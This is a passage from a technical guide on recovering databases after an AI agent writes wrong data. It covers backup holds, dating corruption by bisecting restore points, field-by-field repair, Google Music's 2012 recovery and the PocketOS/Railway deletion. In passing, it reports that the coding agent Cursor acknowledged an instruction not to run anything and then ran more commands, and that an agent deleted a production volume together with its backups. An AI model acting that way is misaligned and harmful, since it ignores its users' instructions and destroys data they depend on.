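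The median in this drill is 25 days. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, only about 8% of the errors would still be hidden after 90 days. The drill's share was higher, so these latencies have a long tail. A lognormal distribution that fits both the median and the 90-day share has a *σ* of about 1.7. Under that distribution, the company would need about 13 months of backups to limit the risk to 5%, and about three and a half years to limit it to 1%. Both retention periods are extrapolations from a 90-day drill, and the second is especially uncertain.

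Before paying for such long retention, the company should look at the nine errors that nobody found. If seven of them were in contract categories, a monthly comparison of the agent's changes with the signed contracts might catch most of those. If it caught all seven, only two of the 40 errors (5%) would outlast a 90-day window. A second drill would show how well the comparison works.

A supervisor can also plant errors to measure how many a reviewer misses. If the supervisor adds 20 wrong records to the reviewer's daily samples and the reviewer catches 12, the miss rate is 40%. The 15 days in the sampling example then become 25.

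A drill can give misleading results. Staff who know about it may look more carefully than usual, which shortens the measured latency. Errors in harmless fields may stay hidden longer than errors in fields people use every day, because nobody complains about them. The drill also deliberately avoids payments, so the company still has to estimate the latency for bank details from its payment dates.

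Every backup made during the drill contains the planted errors. The company should keep the list of correct values for as long as it keeps those backups, and use it to correct the records again after restoring any of them. Otherwise, a restore a year later could put 40 deliberate errors back into the live data.

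## Stopping expiry, dating the error and repairing the data

When someone first suspects that an agent has written wrong data, the organisation should stop the agent's writes, suspend expiry for every kind of backup and log, and only then investigate. An investigation can take weeks, and the system would otherwise keep deleting old copies during that time.

### Stopping the agent and the deletions

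An administrator stops the writes by revoking the agent's permission to change data. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, cites a user who told the coding agent Cursor not to run anything. Cursor acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. The administrator should keep the agent's account, its instructions and the records of its runs, because investigators will need them to find out what the agent changed.

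Stopping the agent also protects old copies in systems that keep a fixed number of them. In the wholesaler's contract register, each extra day the agent works deletes about 20 old versions.

The hold should start with the copies that expire first. At the wholesaler, these are those of the contract register (five days) and the sales tables (seven days).

| What may expire | How to stop it |
|---|---|
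| Copies made by a backup product | Place a hold on them in the product |
| A database's own automated backups | Restore the oldest available moment into a separate database and take a manual snapshot of it |
| Old table versions in a data warehouse | Pause the clean-up job and copy the oldest version into a new table |
| Old versions of files | Suspend the rule that deletes them |
| Pinned snapshots | Tell whoever is responsible not to release them |
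| Logs | Export them to storage that has no deletion schedule |

Many backup products offer a "legal hold", which vendors designed for court cases but which also stops copies from expiring. In AWS's backup service, a copy under a legal hold stays until someone with sufficient permissions releases it. The hold covers only copies that the service itself made and, according to AWS, excludes any it has already marked as expired or begun to delete.

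In the database service RDS, securing the snapshots does not necessarily protect the continuous backups. AWS's *Amazon Relational Database Service backups* explains that RDS treats periodic snapshots from the backup service as manual backups and continuous backups as automated ones, and that the two follow different retention rules. AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* warns that switching off automated backups, which an administrator might do to stop the rotation, deletes all the existing ones.

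Lifting a hold can also destroy copies. HYCU, which sells backup software, says in *Managing legal hold* that overdue restore points expire at the next maintenance run after the hold ends. Before lifting the hold, the organisation should finish and check the repair, and store any old copy it still wants under a separate pin.

### How a week's delay loses the last clean copy

Suppose a wholesaler copies its product table every morning, keeps each copy until it is 35 days old and deletes it the next morning. On Tuesday 3 March 2026, after the morning copy, an agent overwrites 400 prices in one bulk update. A clerk notices an odd price on Thursday 2 April, just before the Easter weekend, and reports it. Her manager decides to investigate before telling the database administrator.

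| Date | What happens | Oldest copy | Clean copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 2 April | The clerk reports a wrong price | 26 February | 6 |
| Tuesday 7 April | The staff are back and comparing prices | 3 March | 1 |
| Wednesday 8 April | The system deletes the copy of 3 March | 4 March | 0 |
| Thursday 9 April | The manager confirms the error and asks for a hold | 5 March | 0 |

The detection latency was 30 days and the recovery window was 35 days, so the retention period was long enough. The company lost its last clean copy because it waited for confirmation. If the administrator had placed the hold on 2 April, all six clean copies would have survived.

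A suspicion of corruption is enough reason to place a hold, because a hold after a false alarm costs very little. For the 1 TB database in the earlier examples, an extra week of daily increments takes up 70 GB, which costs about €1.40 a month at the assumed price.

The person who notices a wrong price usually can't place a hold. HYCU's product, for example, requires an administrator role. The organisation should decide in advance who can order a hold, and name a deputy for weekends and holidays.

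### Dating the onset from the agent's log

Once the copies are safe, the investigators need the date of the first wrong write, because it determines which copies are clean. If the log goes back far enough, they can find the write that produced each known wrong value. The corruption began no later than the earliest of these writes, but it may have begun earlier, since nobody has yet looked for other errors.

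The investigators then work backwards from that date, comparing a random sample of the agent's writes from each earlier week with their sources. If 5% of a week's writes were wrong, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A week may still contain a few errors when 60 checks find none, so it is worth also checking the one or two weeks before the first clean result.

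An agent's mistakes often begin with a new model version, instruction or data source, so the writes just before and after such a change are worth checking closely. The date of the change is only a clue, though. Google's music service lost tracks to a program that was redesigned on 6 February 2012, but the underlying fault had been growing more likely even before the redesign, so some tracks may have disappeared earlier.

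### Dating the onset by halving the range of copies

If the log is too short, the investigators can test the restore points. They restore the middle copy and check it for the error. If the error is there, the first corrupted copy is that one or an older one. Otherwise, it is a newer one. Each test halves the range left to search. Programmers use the same method to find the change that broke a program, and the version-control system Git has a command for it called bisect.

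With *n* copies, the number of tests needed is at most

⌈log₂(*n* + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and the extra 1 allows for the possibility that none of the copies is corrupt. For the 59 copies of the thinned schedule, log₂(60) is 5.9, so six tests are enough. A full year of daily copies needs nine.

In this example, the copies are numbered from 1 (the oldest) to 59 (the newest), and the corruption first appears in copy 13:

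| Test | Copy tested | Result | First corrupt copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Corrupt | 1 to 30 |
| 2 | 15 | Corrupt | 1 to 15 |
| 3 | 7 | Clean | 8 to 15 |
| 4 | 11 | Clean | 12 to 15 |
| 5 | 13 | Corrupt | 12 or 13 |
| 6 | 12 | Clean | 13 |

Copy 12 is the last clean one. Copies in that part of the thinned schedule are at most a week apart, so the investigators now know when the corruption began to within a week. If it had begun in the period covered by monthly copies, they would know only to within a month.

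The investigators have to run the same test on every copy they restore, and it has to cover all the records that might be wrong. Looking up one misfiled contract in each copy dates only that error, and the agent may have misfiled others months earlier. A better test for contracts would be to count those filed as expired although the signed document is still in force. The investigators can list the end dates from the signed documents once and compare that list with every copy.

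#### When the corruption comes and goes

Halving works only if every copy after the first corrupt one is also corrupt. That may not be true if an employee corrects a record that the agent later corrupts again, or if an agent that reclassifies documents every night files the same document differently from week to week.

Suppose an agent enters a wrong bank account for a supplier, and the error is in copies 10 to 14. A clerk corrects it before copy 15, but the agent repeats the mistake before copy 40. Investigators test copy 30 first, find it clean, search only newer copies, and conclude that the corruption began with copy 40. Copy 39 has the right account for that supplier, but the agent's first error is in copy 10, and other suppliers' accounts may have been wrong since then.

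After finding a boundary, the investigators should also test several copies from well before it. If any of them is corrupt, the corruption has come and gone, and they have to test every copy. A script can do this unattended, loading only the affected table from each copy. At 20 minutes per copy, testing 59 copies takes about 20 hours, compared with two hours for six. The script can also list the field's value in each copy, which shows when it went wrong, when someone corrected it and when it went wrong again.

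A test that sometimes misses the error causes the same trouble, because one false "clean" result sends the search into the wrong half of the copies. If the test checks only a random sample of records, the investigators should use a larger sample or repeat the test before they rule out half of the copies.

### Why restoring the whole database is usually wrong

Restoring an old copy over the live database removes the agent's errors, but also everybody's correct work since that copy. In the earlier product table example, 9,000 prices had changed within 60 days, 400 of them by the agent. A full restore would correct those 400 and bring back outdated values for the other 8,600. It would also delete two months of orders if they are in the same database.

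Restoring the database to an earlier date would not change the records in other systems. The bank would still have payments for orders that no longer existed in the database, and customers would still have invoices with numbers that the database would issue again.

A full restore makes sense when someone notices the error within an hour or so, or when the agent is the only one that writes to the database. It can also be right for a single table that hasn't changed since the error, such as a list of tax rates. In other cases, the organisation should restore the old copy into a separate database and correct only what the agent damaged.

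### A selective repair, record by record

For each field the agent wrote, the repair team compares three values: the one in the clean copy, the one the agent entered (found in the log or a later backup), and the current one in the live database.

In the following invented example, the team has a clean copy of a price list from the morning of 3 March. The agent changed prices between 3 and 20 March, and the team compares them on 20 April.

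| Product | Clean copy | Agent's value | Current value | What the team learns from the log and the supplier's list | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven | €2,400 | €240 | €240 | Nobody has changed it since | Restore €2,400 |
| Mixer | €310 | €325 | €325 | The supplier's list gives €325 | Keep €325, as the agent was right |
| Kettle | €45 | €54 | €45 | An employee has already corrected it | Leave it |
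| Fridge | €900 | €1,900 | €950 | An employee entered the supplier's new price on 2 April | Keep €950 |
| Dishwasher | €1,200 | €1,000 | €1,100 | An employee raised the price by 10% on 25 March | Enter €1,320 |
| Toaster | €80 | €60 | €60 | An employee had entered €85 on 10 March, two days before the agent's change | Enter €85 |
| Grill | None | €500 | €500 | The agent added the product on 15 March | Check it against the supplier's list |

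A person's later edit needs checking because it may be based on the agent's error. The employee who changed the fridge's price copied it from the supplier, so it doesn't depend on the agent's mistake. The employee who changed the dishwasher's price added 10% to the agent's wrong price of €1,000. Restoring the clean price of €1,200 would undo a deliberate increase, and keeping €1,100 would preserve part of the error. The correct price is €1,320, the clean price plus 10%. If the log doesn't record how an employee arrived at a value, the team has to ask.

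The toaster's price in the clean copy was correct when the copy was made but out of date by the time the agent made its change. The right price is in the log, if the log stores old values, or in a backup from the morning of 12 March.

A script can sort the records into groups by comparing the three values, but it can't tell the oven from the mixer, since both still have the value the agent wrote. Someone has to check the supplier's list, unless the error follows a pattern. If the agent dropped the last digit of some prices, for example, the script can pick out those that are exactly a tenth of the old ones.

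The comparison should go field by field. HYCU's *AI Resilience Part 5* describes a hypothetical case in which an agent wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity in Salesforce. Before anyone notices, the salesperson adds notes from a customer meeting to the same record. Restoring the whole record would erase the notes, while restoring only the downgraded field would keep them.

The team then needs to write the corrections safely:

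1. Take a pinned snapshot of the live data, in case the repair itself goes wrong.
2. Try the repair on a few records and check that the application shows them properly.
3. Apply the rest with a script under its own account, so that the log separates the corrections from the agent's writes.
4. Let the script change a field only if its current value is still the one in the comparison table, because an employee may have edited it since.
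5. Save the old and the new value of every correction.
6. Check a random sample of the corrected records against their sources.

The agent that made the errors shouldn't do the repair. Vanlightly argues that whatever caused the mistake can also spoil the agent's attempt to fix it. He doubts that an agent that has lost track of the real state of the data should try. An agent with a correct list of changes might repair the data correctly, but an ordinary script can apply the same list more predictably.

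As with planted errors, the team should keep the list of corrections as long as the corrupted backups exist, and reapply it after restoring any of them.

### Correcting copies in other systems

An error has usually spread to other systems by the time someone finds it. In HYCU's example, the wrong sales figure changes the quarterly forecast, and a workflow in Jira, a project-management tool, then moves staff to other projects. Correcting only the sales record would leave the forecast and the staffing wrong.

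The repair team should first pause any automatic exchange between the systems. If two systems synchronise in both directions, the one that hasn't been repaired may write the wrong value back. The team then corrects the original record, followed by the data that came from it. It only needs to reload plain copies from the corrected source, but it must recalculate figures such as monthly totals for every period since the error began.

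Some systems add new entries but never overwrite old ones. Vanlightly suggests retracting an error in such a system by publishing a corrected entry, which downstream systems can process like any other. A company similarly reverses a wrong invoice with a credit note. The wrong entry and the corrected one both stay visible, so an auditor can see what happened.

People may also have acted on the wrong value. If three customers bought the oven for €240, correcting the price list doesn't change their orders, and the company has to decide whether to honour the price. A supplier who received the wrong order needs a phone call. The log of outgoing messages and exports since the error began is the best guide to whom the company should contact.

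### How Google Music recovered its tracks

Google's 2012 recovery of deleted music is one of the few repairs that a company has described step by step. Faulty software deleted the files, so the case differs from an agent writing wrong values, but nobody noticed the loss for a month.

The program was meant to remove audio files that users had deleted, as Google's privacy policy required. It worked in stages on temporary copies of the data, and each stage worked correctly only if the one before it had finished. As the service grew, the early stages took longer, and later stages sometimes ran on data that wasn't ready and removed the wrong files. The redesigned version first ran on 6 February and removed only references to files. Nothing seemed wrong, so Google let a second stage remove the audio itself.

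On 7 March, the day after the first complaint, an engineer found that one track had lost the reference to its audio. He traced the loss to the deletion program instead of just restoring the reference. The team switched the program off and then ran a large search, which showed by 8 March that about 600,000 references were missing.

While the program was off, Google couldn't delete files that users wanted gone, so some engineers looked for the fault while others began the recovery. The backups were on tape at outside storage sites. The team split the work into 5,475 restore jobs. Typing these in at one command a minute would have taken a person more than three days, so engineers wrote a program to request them. The jobs needed 5,337 tapes. Trucks delivered the tapes, and technicians loaded them by hand because an earlier disaster exercise had shown this to be hundreds of times faster than using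 the tape robots.

By the morning of 10 March, the team had recovered only 74% of the 436,223 tracks on tape. The storage company had left out 1,862 of the tapes, and 17 others were faulty. Google had included redundant data in the backups to cover such losses, so it sent for the extra tapes. A day later, more than 99.95% of the restore was complete. The engineers tried the last steps on a small sample first, but then spent two days dealing with an unrelated failure. Users had all 436,223 tracks back on 13 March, a week after the first complaint.

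Most of the roughly 161,000 tracks that had never been backed up came from Google's own store or from promotions, so the originals were intact. Collecting the rest from users' devices took more than a week. Google doesn't say how many tracks, if any, it failed to recover, but any upload whose owner no longer had the file would have been lost.

The team could tell exactly what to restore because a missing reference is easy to detect. If the program had instead attached the wrong song to 600,000 titles, the search on 8 March would have found nothing wrong.

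### When no clean copy survives

An organisation without a clean backup may still have the right values elsewhere. The agent's log may include the old values. A test database, an exported spreadsheet or a report attached to an email may date from before the corruption began. Other systems that received the data may also still have the right values, unless they took the wrong ones as updates. The next places to look are outside records, such as bank statements, suppliers' invoices and customers' own copies of contracts.

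#### PocketOS and its outside records

PocketOS had to rebuild records this way in April 2026, after an agent took nine seconds to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted its database. The deletion also removed the backups in that volume, and the newest backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote about the deletion a day later.

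PocketOS restored it and spent Saturday helping car-rental firms reconstruct their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were.

None of these sources could fully replace the database. A payment history can show who paid and how much, but not which car a customer was due to collect, and it doesn't include unpaid bookings. After PocketOS restored the old backup, its newest clients no longer had accounts in the database, but Stripe was still charging them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out.

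Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that Railway later recovered the database and that the customer has all its data. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site, but the deletion command had also made backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

Crane confirmed the recovery. He and Railway's chief executive both said that the restore took 30 minutes from the moment they made direct contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April, and Crane was still waiting for an answer more than 30 hours later. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". No outsider seems to have checked this, but Crane had criticised Railway harshly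 and had little reason to exaggerate its success.

Several accounts still give the earlier version. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treats the three months of data as permanently lost, and the OECD's entry lists significant data loss without mentioning the recovery.

An organisation in this position should ask its provider at once whether it holds other copies, and keep asking until someone with access to them replies. DataTalks.Club also got its database back from a snapshot that only AWS could reach. Providers keep such copies to recover from fires and failed disks, so the copies are likely to be recent. They can undo a deletion noticed the same day, but probably not an error that began three months ago. Railway's new rule of holding every deletion for 48 hours has the same limit.

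The organisation should also keep a list of everything it rebuilds by hand. If the original data turns up later, as it did for PocketOS, someone has to merge it with the rebuilt records and the work people have done in the meantime.

Finding the records to repair is harder after silent corruption than after data loss. PocketOS knew that everything from the previous three months was missing. After silent corruption, all the records are still there, and a company without a log may have to check thousands to find the few hundred that are wrong.

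#### Marking records that nobody can correct

Some values will have no surviving source. Leaving a suspect value in place invites people to trust it, and simply clearing the field creates another problem, because a program may fill in a default or treat the blank as zero. The better course is to mark the record as unverified and keep the suspect value where people can see it. The mark should include

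- the field in question and the date from which its value is in doubt,
- the number of the agent's run, if anyone knows it,
- the last value known to be right, with its date, and
- the evidence that would settle the matter, such as a letter from the customer.

The mark on an unverified value has to affect what the software does. A payment program should block payments to an unverified bank account, and a report should either leave out unverified figures or give the total with and without them. Any export should include the mark, or the next system will treat the value as sound.

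If the organisation knows that some records in a group are wrong but not which ones, it has to mark the whole group. In the earlier example with a 30-day log, the company couldn't tell who had made about 4,500 of the price changes. It would mark all 4,500 and check the best-selling products first. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 150 hours, so some marks may stay for months.

Many marks can be cleared the next time someone uses the record. The wholesaler can't tell which of its customers' tax codes the agent corrupted, but it can print the code on each customer's next invoice and ask the customer to confirm it. If a customer doesn't reply, the mark should stay.
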